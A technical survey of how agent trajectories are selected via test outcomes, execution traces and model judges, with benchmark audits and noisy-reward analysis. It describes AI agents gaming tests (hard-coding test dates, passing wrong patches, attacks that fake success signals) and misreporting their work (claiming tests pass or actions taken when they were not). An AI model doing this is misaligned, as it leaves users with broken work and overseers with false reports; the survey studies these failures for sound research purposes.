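# Signals for selecting agent trajectories: verifiable outcomes, execution traces and model-written critiques

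## Trajectories, selection and the three kinds of signal

A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a shell command, a file edit or a click on a web page. Software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next action. The loop ends when the model stops or its budget runs out. The harness is the code around the model that controls what the model sees and which tools it has. Models sample their output partly at random, so two runs of the same task usually differ, and one may succeed where the other fails. Trajectory selection means deciding which of these runs to submit, imitate, reward or build on, which requires some signal of which runs are good.

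A trajectory is the full sequence of messages, actions and observations in one attempt. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) writes it as τ = (q, a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T), where q is the task, aₜ is the action at step t and oₜ is what the environment returned. A trajectory has two parts, the execution trace and the narration. The execution trace records the agent's actions and their results: tool calls, outputs, errors and changed files. (Many papers use "trace" for the whole trajectory.) The narration is what the agent writes about its own work, including its reasoning between actions and its closing summary. The narration can disagree with the execution trace. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a booking agent's last message is "Your flight has been booked", but success depends on whether the database holds a reservation.

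### A constructed example

Take an invented case, small enough to work through by hand. A function called next_day should return the day after a given date. For 31 December 2025 it returns 1 January 2025, because the month wraps round and the year stays put. The task is to fix the wrong dates at year end. One attempt leaves this log:

```
think    The month wraps from 12 to 1, but the year never goes up.
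run      next_day(2025-12-31)             ->  2025-01-01
edit     dates.py: return date + 1 day    ->  saved
run      test_dates.py                    ->  2 passed
finish   The function now rolls over into the new year.
```

The lines marked "think" and "finish" are narration, and the rest is execution trace. The run and the patch it leaves behind (the change to the code) together make a candidate: one trajectory with its final result, competing with others for the same task. Call this one A. It is a correct fix. Three more runs give three more candidates:

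- B opened the test file, found the two dates in it and wrote a special case for each. Any other 31 December still comes out wrong.
- C rewrote the function so that it works for every date. In passing it changed an error message from "expected a date" to "argument must be a date". A hidden test checks for the old wording, which the task never mentioned.
- D edited the wrong line, and the bug remains. The last test run in its log shows two failures. It ends with a confident summary: the bug is gone and all tests pass.

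So A and C are correct, B and D are wrong, and a good signal should tell the pairs apart.

### What each signal reads and what it returns

A verifiable outcome is the pass-or-fail result of a program that checks an agent's final answer or final state against a stated condition, regardless of the steps the agent took. For the booking agent, the program checks for a row in a database. For code, it usually runs a test suite. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real GitHub issues, a patch passes only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others.

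An execution trace records what an agent did but doesn't include a rating, so it has to be converted into a score, and arithmetic can be enough for this. In *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compute seven quantities from an agent's event log, including whether the set of files it touches shrinks as the run goes on and whether it tries something different after an error. They then take a weighted average to get a score between 0 and 1, without using a model.

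A critique is a written assessment of a candidate by a model, called the judge. It may be prose, a set of answers to a rubric (a list of weighted written criteria), or a bare score. Some trained critics, such as the SWE-Critix models in *SWE-CRITIX* (Hu and Chong, 2026), return a verdict with an explanation. What a judge reads can vary from task to task. In *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026), one judge model picks the best of three attempts on several benchmarks. It reads only the final answers for search questions, only the patches for two of the coding benchmarks, and the complete trajectories for two other benchmarks, where there is no separate patch to extract.

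All of these are verifiers, a term for any procedure, whether a program or a model, that assigns a score to a candidate. Below are the scores that three verifiers might give the constructed candidates. The trace check's score depends only on whether the last test run in the log was clean. The judge's scores are invented and assume a judge that gives some weight to the closing summary.

| Candidate | In truth | Test suite | Last test run in log clean? | Judge's score |
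|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | pass | yes | 0.9 |
| B | wrong | pass | yes | 0.5 |
| C | correct | fail | yes | 0.7 |
| D | wrong | fail | no | 0.8 |

The test suite makes one error of each kind. Passing B is a false acceptance and failing C is a false rejection.

The three kinds of signal can overlap. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write ten tests for each issue. A program runs these tests against every candidate patch and gives the verdict, but a model decided what counts as correct. They also fine-tuned a model to judge each attempt from the task, the whole trajectory and the patch. Its score is the probability it gives to the word YES, divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. This judge is partly a trace reader because it sees every test output the agent produced along the way, but it also sees the agent's narration.

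The literature usually calls verifiers that run tests "execution-based" and models that score a candidate without running anything "execution-free". The second label is a bit misleading, since an execution-free judge may read pages of execution results. Its training may also depend on execution. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trains its judge on trajectories labelled by whether they passed the provided tests, so any error in those tests enters the training data. Even the purely arithmetical score of Li and colleagues relies partly on the agent's narration, because one of its seven parts compares the thought before each action with the action itself.

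### Picking one finished attempt

The plainest use of a signal is to run the agent N times, score every finished attempt and submit the winner. For a verifier V, the rule is

τ* = arg max V(τᵢ), over i = 1, …, N.

The verifier must choose a trajectory without access to the answers used to grade its choice. In *LatentSift* (2026), for instance, it cannot use the held-out tests that later decide whether its choice was right, but it can run the repository's existing tests or new ones that a model writes.

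Three rates describe how well a verifier selects among attempts. Pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt. Best@N is the fraction of tasks for which the attempt the verifier picks from N is correct. The oracle rate is the fraction of tasks for which at least one of the N attempts is correct, which is the success rate of a perfect verifier (many papers report this as Pass@N). The difference between the oracle rate and Pass@1 is the most that any verifier can gain by selecting from that pool.

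In the constructed case, Pass@1 is 50% and the oracle 100%. The judge picks A, but the test suite gives A and B the same top score. Choosing by test score is therefore random, with an expected success rate of 50%, the same as with no selection.

Published results show that selection can leave much of the gap between a single attempt and the oracle unclosed. Zou and colleagues ran the model MiniMax-M2.7 on SWE-bench Verified. A single attempt solved 75.47% of tasks, the model's own pick from three attempts solved 75.85%, and the oracle of three solved 82.20%. The 0.38-point gain from selection was about 6% of the available gain and smaller than the variation between runs. With a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same method raised the score from 72.60% to 74.30%, about a fifth of the way to the oracle's 80.60%. Jain and colleagues closed a larger share of the gap. Their 32-billion-parameter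 agent had a Pass@1 of 34.4% and an oracle of 64.4% over 26 attempts, and a verifier combining tests with a judge reached 51.0%, a little over half the gap. Because the agents, the number of attempts and the verifiers all differ, these fractions can't be used to rank the methods.

A more controlled comparison has different selectors choose from the same pool of attempts. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), a trained verifier with 4 billion parameters reached 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model, reached 84.3% when choosing from the same attempts.

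### Keeping attempts as training data

Selection can also determine which trajectories a model trains on. In *SWE-smith* (2025), a strong model attempts a set of tasks, tests identify which attempts succeeded, and a student model trains only on those trajectories. This method is called rejection sampling. The sampler and the student can also be the same model. In one set-up in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024), a model improves by training on its own successful trajectories.

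Trajectory datasets have grown quickly. Jain and colleagues collected 3,321 successful trajectories from 2,048 tasks, and fine-tuning on them raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 34.4%. The public CoderForge-Preview corpus, which Li and colleagues use, contains 258,134 trajectories, of which 155,144 pass their tests.

Training-data selection keeps every trajectory that meets a threshold rather than only the best one, so several attempts at one task can be kept, and a task with no passing attempt contributes nothing. Mistakes also last longer, because the student learns to copy a wrong trajectory in the training set, whereas a wrong pick under Best@N spoils one submission. Filtering the constructed candidates by the test suite keeps A and B, so the student would learn to hard-code test dates as well as to fix the bug. It also discards C's rewrite,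 which is good.

Passing the tests is a coarse filter even when the tests are right, because the student imitates the whole run, including its detours. Li and colleagues drew sets of 1,024 passing trajectories by different rules and fine-tuned the same model on each set, with everything else held equal. The untuned model solved 24.4% of SWE-bench Verified. Fine-tuning on a random set brought this to 24.8%, on the set with the highest trace scores to 27.6%, and on the set with the lowest to 21.8%, which is worse than no fine-tuning. A set chosen by a GPT-4o judge with a rubric did best, at 28.4%. They ran each fine-tuning only once, so the 0.8-point difference between the judge and the trace score may well be noise. The 5.8-point difference between the sets with the highest and lowest trace scores seems harder to dismiss.

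Some pipelines require two signals to agree. *ClawTrack* (2026) keeps a trajectory only if its outcome is correct and a model grading its process against a task-specific rubric gives it an average score of at least 0.65.

### Weighting attempts in reinforcement learning

Rejection sampling trains the model on the kept attempts, treating them all alike, and makes no use of the discarded ones. Reinforcement learning also trains on attempts that rejection sampling would discard. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model produces trajectories, a reward function scores them, an algorithm updates the model to raise the expected reward, and the updated model produces the next batch. The reward can come from a program, a learned evaluator or both.

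A score alone doesn't tell the algorithm how hard to push. A reward of 0.7 is good on a task where the model usually gets 0.2 and poor where it usually gets 0.9. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, handles this by comparing attempts at the same task. It samples a group of G attempts with rewards R₁, …, R_G and gives attempt i the advantage

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ,

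where μ is the mean reward of the group and σ its standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. With reward only at the end, every token of an attempt gets the same advantage, so a wasteful step inside a winning run gains as much as the step that solved the problem. (DeepSeekMath also has a variant that scores each reasoning step.)

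Suppose the four constructed candidates form a group and the test suite supplies the reward. The rewards for A, B, C and D are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update therefore pushes the model towards B's hard-coded dates as strongly as towards A's real fix, and away from C's correct rewrite as strongly as from D. If the judge supplies the reward instead, the scores have a mean of 0.725 and a standard deviation of about 0.148, so the advantages are roughly +1.18 for A, −1.52 for B, −0.17 for C and +0.51 for D. This judge would have picked the right candidate under Best@4, where only the top score counts, but using its scores as a reward also trains the model to be more like D.

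*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) notes that for pass/fail rewards, σ = √(k(G − k)) / G when k of G attempts pass. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the seven failures gets −0.38. The paper also proves that the size of the update for a task is proportional to σ, so the update is largest when half the attempts pass and zero when all pass or all fail.

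Unanimous groups are common. If the model solves a task with probability p, a group of G attempts is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. When the model solves a task one time in twenty, 66% of groups of eight are unanimous. On Big-Math, a collection of about 215,000 mathematics problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the overall figure at 44% for groups of eight. Two popular variants of GRPO change how σ is handled. Dr. GRPO does not divide by σ, and DAPO discards unanimous groups. A verifier that returns graded scores would rarely produce a unanimous group, which is one reason to use judges as a source of reward, provided the small differences between their scores reflect real differences in quality.

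### Choosing what to extend in a search

The remaining use comes during a search, before there is a final result to submit. The search keeps several partial solutions or program versions and uses the signal to choose which to work on next.

Some searches branch within a single task. *SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, 2024) arranges a coding agent's possible runs as a tree, with each action leading to a new state. A model reads the trajectory up to a given state and returns a number for how promising the state is and a written explanation, which the agent sees if the search returns to the parent state and tries again. A fixed formula then chooses the state to expand. It adds bonuses for rarely visited branches and shallow depth to the value estimate, and subtracts a penalty that grows with depth. On SWE-bench Lite, this search gave a 23% relative improvement over agents without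 it, averaged over five models. Web agents also cannot see much of the state, such as the contents of the site's database. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024) therefore has a model estimate the value of a state from the task and the screenshots so far.

Other systems evolve whole programs. AlphaEvolve, the system behind *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), keeps a population of programs written by a language model, and a deterministic evaluator runs and scores each one. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of loop for packing items into bins, among other problems. If a program uses a fraction e more bins than a theoretical minimum, its fitness is 1/(1 + e), so a program that uses 5% more bins than that minimum scores 0.952. The archive groups programs by features such as complexity and keeps the fittest in each group, which stops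 one early leader from crowding out the rest. At the end, the system selects by plain arg max, returning the fittest program overall.

A good search rule deliberately avoids always taking the top scorer, and the one in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) shows the trade-off in a line. There a coding agent repeatedly modifies its own code, and an archive keeps the versions. With s for a version's score on benchmark tasks and c for its number of working children, *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) gives the chance of selection as proportional to

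1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + c).

A version that solves 60% of its tasks and already has three children gets a weight of 0.731 / 4 = 0.183. A version that solves only 40% and has no children gets 0.269, so the search picks it about 1.5 times as often as the stronger version. The later paper *Hyperagents* (2026) keeps this weighting but replaces the fixed midpoint of 0.5 with one based on the scores of the three best agents in the archive.

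### Judging the whole range of scores

Best@N depends only on which candidate scores highest. Filtering and reinforcement learning also use the other candidates' scores, which two further measures cover.

AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a verifier scores a random correct candidate above a random incorrect one, with ties counting half. A perfect verifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5 on average. The constructed case has four pairs of correct and incorrect candidates: A–B, A–D, C–B and C–D. The judge orders all but C–D correctly, for an AUC of 0.75. The test suite orders A–D correctly, reverses C–B and ties on the other two, for an AUC of 0.5.

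Calibration is the agreement between a score and the share of candidates with that score that are correct. Shum and colleagues give the example of a verifier whose score of 0.9 corresponds to only a 60% chance of being correct. Expected calibration error, the standard summary, groups candidates by score, takes the gap between the average score and the fraction correct in each group, and averages the gaps. Squaring every score of the constructed judge would leave its ranking, Best@4 and AUC unchanged, but would lower its average score from 0.725 to about 0.55, much nearer to the 50% of candidates that are correct. A good ranking is therefore not evidence that a candidate at a cut-off such as 0.65 has a 65% chance of being correct.

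Judges with similar AUC can also differ in Best@N. Shum and colleagues scored 32 attempts per task by the model Qwen3-Coder-Flash, whose single attempts solve 51.6% of SWE-bench Verified. Selecting attempts with their own judge, which had an AUC of 0.783, raised this to 62.0%. An older judge, trained on the SWE-Gym dataset, had an AUC of 0.776 but reached only 51.2%, no better than a single attempt. Part of the reason may be that they computed AUC over all tasks pooled, so a judge can raise its AUC by giving higher scores to attempts at easy tasks, which doesn't help it choose between 32 attempts at the same task. One wrong attempt with an extremely high score is also enough to lose a task under Best@32, but has little effect on AUC.

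## Verifiable outcomes: how checks work and when their verdicts mislead

Computing Pass@1, Best@N or AUC requires knowing which attempts are correct. In most of the results above, a program determined this by checking the outcome. Such a program can go wrong by inspecting the wrong thing or by checking a condition that differs from what the task requires.

### What each kind of check compares

Answer matching is the simplest check. A model working on a mathematics problem usually writes its final answer inside a marked box, and a program extracts the contents and compares them with a stored answer. Comparing raw text would fail 12/36 where the stored answer is 1/3. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use a checker that also tests whether two numbers or fractions are equal. Checkers of this type still reject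 many right answers because of the way the model wrote them. Cai and colleagues cite an analysis of one training set in which over 38% of the responses that a rule-based checker had marked wrong were right. (That is a share of the rejected responses. The false-rejection rate is the share of correct responses that the checker rejects, which is a different number.)

For code, the check needs two sets of tests. In Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, a benchmark of long coding tasks, "fail-to-pass" tests fail on the original code and cover the requested change, while "pass-to-pass" tests already succeed and cover existing behaviour. A patch resolves a task only if both sets succeed once it is applied. Both are needed because a patch could pass the fail-to-pass tests by breaking some other feature, and an empty patch would pass the pass-to-pass tests.

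In the constructed case, the two tests with year-end dates are fail-to-pass, and the hidden test for the error message's wording is pass-to-pass. Candidate B passes all three, which is a false acceptance, and candidate C fails the wording test, which is a false rejection. Catching B requires more tests, while accepting C requires loosening or deleting one, so reducing one type of error can easily increase the other.

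Tests can also fail for reasons unrelated to the patch. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* evaluation leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its infrastructure. Some tests need network access, and some versions of the code are incompatible with their listed dependencies.

Many agents perform tasks that change something, such as cancelling an order or filling in a spreadsheet, and a program then checks the final state. In τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated airline and shop customers, the main check compares the database at the end of the run with the one the task should produce. But a task often has several acceptable end states. A check that reads a total from cell B7 will fail a correct spreadsheet with the total in B8. Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Graders?*, note that benchmarks for agents that operate a computer now use programmatic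 checks for professional work such as spreadsheets, 3D diagrams and financial memos. Acceptable memos can differ from one another much more than acceptable tables of bookings can. Checking only the final state also misses how the agent reached it, such as whether it asked the customer to confirm before it issued a refund.

Proof checkers are the strictest of these programs. The model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. Unless the kernel has a bug or the proof brings in an extra axiom, an accepted proof proves the formal statement, but that statement may not be the intended one. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and somebody who forgets this can write a theorem that is much easier than the intended one, or false. The kernel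 also rejects any proof with a gap, including gaps that a mathematician would accept.

### Audits of the tests supplied with a task

The tests in SWE-bench come from real software projects, whose developers wrote them to check one particular change, not to grade agents. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems to build SWE-bench Verified, a version without the unfair tests. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewers flagged 61.1% of the problems for tests that could reject valid solutions. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified come from the 31.7% that OpenAI did not discard.

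Some bad tests remained even after this. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. They found material flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one way of writing the fix. For example, the tests for a problem from the code checker pylint import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the description, so a fix that calls the function anything else fails with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and covered things the description left out. A problem from the algebra library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come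 from a change that fixed three.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark, so it amounts to 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%. The rate among the other 362 is probably lower, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are one cause of repeated failure. This selection also made the audit poorly suited to finding false acceptances, because a problem whose tests accept wrong patches looks easy and never enters the sample. Zhang and colleagues cite a separate audit that found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests accepted wrong patches.

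Models sometimes pass the unfair tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a parameter called edit_only, which the description does not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later Django release. If several attempts at such a task contain good fixes, only those in which the model guessed or remembered the right name pass the tests.

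OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Scale Labs, which built it, had tried to avoid this problem by having experts write a requirements brief for each task and check that its tests were relevant and stable. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro as well and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents that could run the tests and read the code examined each flagged task several times, and a researcher then judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken. Five engineers per task reviewed the same set separately and counted 249 (34.1%). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description called for one space and the hidden test checked for two. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Scale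 Labs revised the benchmark rather than retiring it, and on 22 September 2026 announced SWE-Bench Pro V2, which it described as cleaner and harder to game.

Models can still pass broken tasks. The best score on those 731 tasks had reached 80.3%, so if 27.4% of them are broken and only 72.6% are sound, the top model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the benchmark. The engineers' count raises that minimum to 14.4%. Lax tests explain some of these passes. The engineers named low coverage, which lets an incomplete fix pass, as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agent review's figure was 4.1%.

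*SWE-ABS* (2026) looks for false acceptances directly by strengthening the tests of 251 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Agents' scores fell by 14.56 points on average, all of the top 30 agents changed rank, and the leader dropped to fifth. The average drop was 16.46 points on 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Stronger tests can be too strict, so some of the lost points may come from rejecting correct patches. UTBoost, an earlier method of adding tests, lowered scores by only 0.70 points, which suggests that estimates of false acceptances depend heavily on how thorough the search is.

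Training sets have the same weakness. In Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE*, an agent received the reference patch, the tests and a command line for each task, and tried to write a plausible but wrong fix that would pass the tests. It succeeded on 5,351 of 17,861 tasks (30%), all of which had passed standard validation. That validation checks that the tests fail before the reference patch and pass after it, but doesn't run them on wrong patches. One task was to rename EnumMeta to EnumType, as Python had done. The one-line patch "EnumType = EnumMeta" renames nothing but passes all 20 tests.

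Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should have an audit trail. The trail would list the tests' hidden requirements and the checks for leaked solutions, and include a second score on any cleaner subset.

### Checks that a model writes

All of these checks came with their tasks. Most real work has no check attached, so people have begun to ask models to write one. Writing a check is harder in one respect than solving the task, because the check has to accept every valid solution, including ones its author never thought of, while a solver needs only one. For R2E-Gym, for instance, Jain and colleagues had a model write tests, which were sometimes too weak and sometimes misleading.

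Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, measured how well 19 models write verifiers for 222 tasks. The model gets what an agent solving the task would get and writes a program that returns pass or fail. Yin and colleagues then run the program on hidden candidates in four groups, 4,993 in all:

| Group | Cases | Right verdict | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | 222 | pass | the designated solution to each task |
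| Valid variants | 1,344 | pass | the solution in another form, or a different route to the goal |
| Ordinary errors | 2,629 | fail | untouched starting states, partial solutions, near misses, fixes that break something else |
| Attacks | 798 | fail | candidates that exploit a gap in the check, fake a success signal or interfere with the verifier |

A verifier that demanded an exact copy of the reference solution would get every other group right and fail all the valid variants.

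Yin and colleagues also audited the source benchmarks' own verifiers before using them as the standard, and dropped 45 of 267 tasks. These included all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, 35 of which were dropped because the program that reads the test output counted skipped tests as passes. Another five came from a function-calling benchmark whose answer keys conflicted with its rules on default arguments.

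Every model's verifiers were better at rejecting wrong candidates than at accepting correct ones. Depending on the model, they rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of wrong candidates and accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of correct ones. The best model overall, GPT-6-astra, rejected 94.6% and accepted 67.4%. Acceptance of correct candidates varied widely by task type. Averaged over models, it was 79.2% when the task was to make the right tool calls, 40.2% for code, and 27.7% where the check concerned interactions or final state. Blocking every attack doesn't necessarily make a verifier accurate. On the state tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's verifiers let no attack through but accepted only 23.0% of correct candidates.

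In the records Yin and colleagues analysed, covering nine models, 87.9% to 96.0% of false rejections came from verifiers that returned "fail" for every candidate on their task. For a task in which a customer closes a credit card, GPT-6-astra wrote a verifier with a list of permitted tools that left out a harmless query for looking up past disputes. All nine correct candidates used that query, so the verifier rejected them. The model had tested the verifier on a candidate of its own, but that candidate didn't use the query either. The test returned "fail" because the model had used up its allowance of runs, and the model submitted the verifier anyway.

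In training, a verifier that rejects everything wastes the task but doesn't teach the model anything false. Rejection sampling keeps no attempts from the task, and under GRPO a group of attempts that all fail leaves the model unchanged. The training mix therefore shifts towards tasks with working verifiers. Running the verifier on one solution known to be correct would expose most of these cases, but somebody has to solve the task first.

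*Veritas* is an attempt to write better verifiers without a reference solution. Zhang and colleagues gave an ordinary coding agent a list of the evidence the verifier will receive, a searchable library of 19,603 domain rules that tasks tend to leave unstated, and nine principles for writing checks. They instructed it that when sources of evidence conflict, a before-and-after comparison of the environment, where it can decide the point, overrides the evaluated agent's messages, which are easier to fake.

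They measure agreement with the benchmarks' own verdicts by Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. The test suite in the constructed case agrees with the truth on two candidates out of four. Chance would give the same, so its κ is 0. With the model held fixed, Veritas reached 0.787 on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, where seven ordinary harnesses ranged from 0.164 to 0.726. On two sets of command-line tasks it reached 0.465 and 0.548, against 0.387 and 0.474 for the best alternatives. The command-line results are the fairer test, because Zhang and colleagues added those benchmarks only after they had fixed the design. On SWE-bench Verified the score was 0.720 against 0.693, but there the only correct candidate for each task was the reference patch. A verifier that rejected every unusual fix would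 have lost nothing. Even so, when the generated verifiers erred, they mostly rejected correct solutions, as in *VerifierBench*.

### What random errors do to training

Suppose a verifier accepts a correct attempt with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, and the model solves the task with probability p. If an accepted attempt earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one 0, the expected reward is

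E[R] = tp + f(1 − p) = f + (t − f)p.

If t = 0.8 and f = 0.1, a model that solves 30% of tasks receives an average reward of 0.31, and one that solves 50% receives 0.45. The 20-point gap in success rate becomes a 14-point gap in reward. As long as t exceeds f, these errors weaken the training signal but don't reverse it. Expected reward still rises with p, so an update that raises expected reward also raises the true success rate. The signal disappears when t = f, as with the constructed test suite, which accepts one of two correct candidates and one of two wrong ones, making both rates 0.5.

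Cai and colleagues prove the same relation in the notation of noisy channels and use it to correct for the noise. Given t and f, the corrected reward (R − f) / (t − f) equals the true reward on average. However, GRPO's normalisation within each group cancels any shift or positive rescaling of the rewards, so the corrected rewards give exactly the same advantages as the noisy ones. Cai and colleagues therefore skip the normalisation and use the corrected rewards directly in the update.

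Filtering is much less forgiving than reinforcement learning. Among accepted attempts, the share that is correct is

tp / (f + (t − f)p).

With the same t and f, the share of accepted attempts that are correct is 89% when the model solves the task half the time, but about 30% when it solves it one time in twenty. On hard tasks, most of the attempts that rejection sampling keeps would be wrong, even if the verifier rejects nine wrong attempts out of ten.

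### When errors depend on how the agent worked

The audits suggest that t and f depend on how the agent approaches the task, although the derivation assumes they don't. A narrow test passes fixes that use a certain name, a lax test passes partial fixes, and an answer matcher passes answers in the usual format.

Suppose a model has two ways of attempting a coding task. A genuine repair is correct 80% of the time, and the tests accept 70% of correct repairs and 10% of wrong ones, so its expected reward is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58. Hard-coding the test dates, as B did, is never correct but always passes, so its reward is 1. If the model makes genuine repairs nine times out of ten, the verifier's overall rates are t = 0.70 and f ≈ 0.42, which makes it look informative. Training will nevertheless move the model towards hard-coding, and its true success rate will fall from 72% towards zero. This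 can happen even if the agent never sets out to exploit the tests, because a few attempts find the shortcut by chance and the reward makes it more common.

In general, when t and f can change along with the model's behaviour, a small change in expected reward is

dE[R] = (t − f) dp + p dt + (1 − p) df.

The dp term reflects the model getting better at the task. The dt term reflects correct work becoming more likely to pass the verifier, for instance because the model has learned to put its answer in the box. The df term reflects wrong work becoming more likely to pass, and its weight, 1 − p, is largest on tasks the model rarely solves. Errors that vary only from task to task do less damage under GRPO, since it compares attempts at the same task.

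Cai and colleagues tested noise that depends on the answer's format. Their verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of correct answers in low-risk formats but 45% in high-risk ones, such as answers written outside the box. They trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on these rewards, and its average score over six benchmarks fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after. With their two corrections, which still assumed constant error rates, it reached 31.2% and 31.9%. The formula alone doesn't predict the fall, because a correct answer was still more likely to pass than a wrong one in both kinds of format. However, the formula describes only the average update, and variation around that average may matter more with a small model. This was one model with artificial noise, so the effect may differ in size elsewhere.

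They also ran tests with real checkers and found that trying to correct false rejections can lower the average score. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the rule-based checker averaged 41.1%. When a second model rechecked the rejected answers and could pass them, the average dropped to 39.3%, perhaps because the second model let some wrong answers through. Using the second model's verdicts only to estimate the false-rejection rate, and correcting the update accordingly, gave an average of 43.1%.

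For coding agents, the best evidence comes from Snowflake, which trained a model on 4,889 tasks with their original, lax tests and again with stronger ones. The stronger tests gave better held-out accuracy at every checkpoint, and 200 steps with them produced higher accuracy than the original tests reached in 350. By step 250, the model trained on the original tests was passing every attempt on 40.9% of its tasks, against 29.0% with the stronger tests. Snowflake interprets this as a sign that the model had not really mastered the additional tasks. In a separate comparison, training on 7,500 curated tasks gave scores 1.3 to 7.5 points higher than training on 7,500 tasks that had failed the audit. Training with flawed tests can still improve a model, though. When Snowflake trained a 4-billion-parameter model on unrepaired R2E-Gym tasks, its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 47.4% to 62.0%.

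### Correct results from poor runs

A check can also correctly pass a result that came from a poor run. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,136 passing runs by eight models on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Its program labels each action in a run as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. It then merges several other passing runs of the same task into a branching map of routes known to work, and scores the run from 0 to 100 on how much of a known route it covers and how sensibly it moves between stages. A run that explores, edits and then tests scores well, while one that keeps retrying the same edit scores poorly. The paper calls passing runs that score below 47 "lucky passes". These made up 122 of the runs (10.7%), and their share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

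The headline figure combines different kinds of lucky passes. In 42 of them the agent succeeded by brute force, in 19 it made a short fix without verifying it, and in 5 it explored far too much. In these 66 runs, or 5.8% of all passes, a poor process produced a good result. Another 41 are labelled as partial fixes that passed because the tests had gaps. If that label is right, these are false acceptances of incorrect results. The remaining 15 took a valid but unusual approach, and it's hard to see why they count as lucky. The cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary, since Sahoo and colleagues tuned it on one version of their score and applied it to another.

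The problem looks bigger in customer service. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined successful runs on τ-bench, where success depends mainly on the final state of the database. They called a run a "corrupt success" if the agent broke a policy, misstated a policy, claimed an action it hadn't taken, reported data it hadn't seen, ignored the customer's stated wishes or left a question unanswered. Depending on the model and the domain, 27% to 78% of reported successes had at least one of these faults.

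Corrupt successes greatly inflate measured reliability. If violations are ignored, GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of its attempts at retail tasks, and in all four attempts on 58% of those tasks. When corrupt successes count as failures, no model in the study succeeds in all four attempts on more than 24% of tasks, and the lowest figure is 2%. GPT-5 judged most of these conditions and was also one of the three agents under test. The conditions range from giving a refund the rules forbid to skipping a customer's question, so the 78% shouldn't be read as a rate of serious misconduct. Cao and colleagues did review 131 cases by hand, and also found faults in the benchmark, including accidental successes caused by the simulated customer.

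In a similar example from medicine, Scale Labs ran 16 agent systems on 750 real patient cases in a benchmark called CliniCARE-Bench. Up to one in five correct verdicts rested on an investigation that the case writers had explicitly prohibited.

One reply is that for some tasks only the result matters. A formal proof is valid however many dead ends came before it, and a program that packs items into fewer bins is just as good if the search that found it was messy. When an agent submits the best of several patches, the project merges the patch, not the run that produced it. Yin and colleagues build this view into their benchmark, which counts a different route as valid if it meets every requirement and treats a verifier that rejects it as wrong. Judging the process also has a drawback, as the 15 valid but unusual runs in *AgentLens* show.

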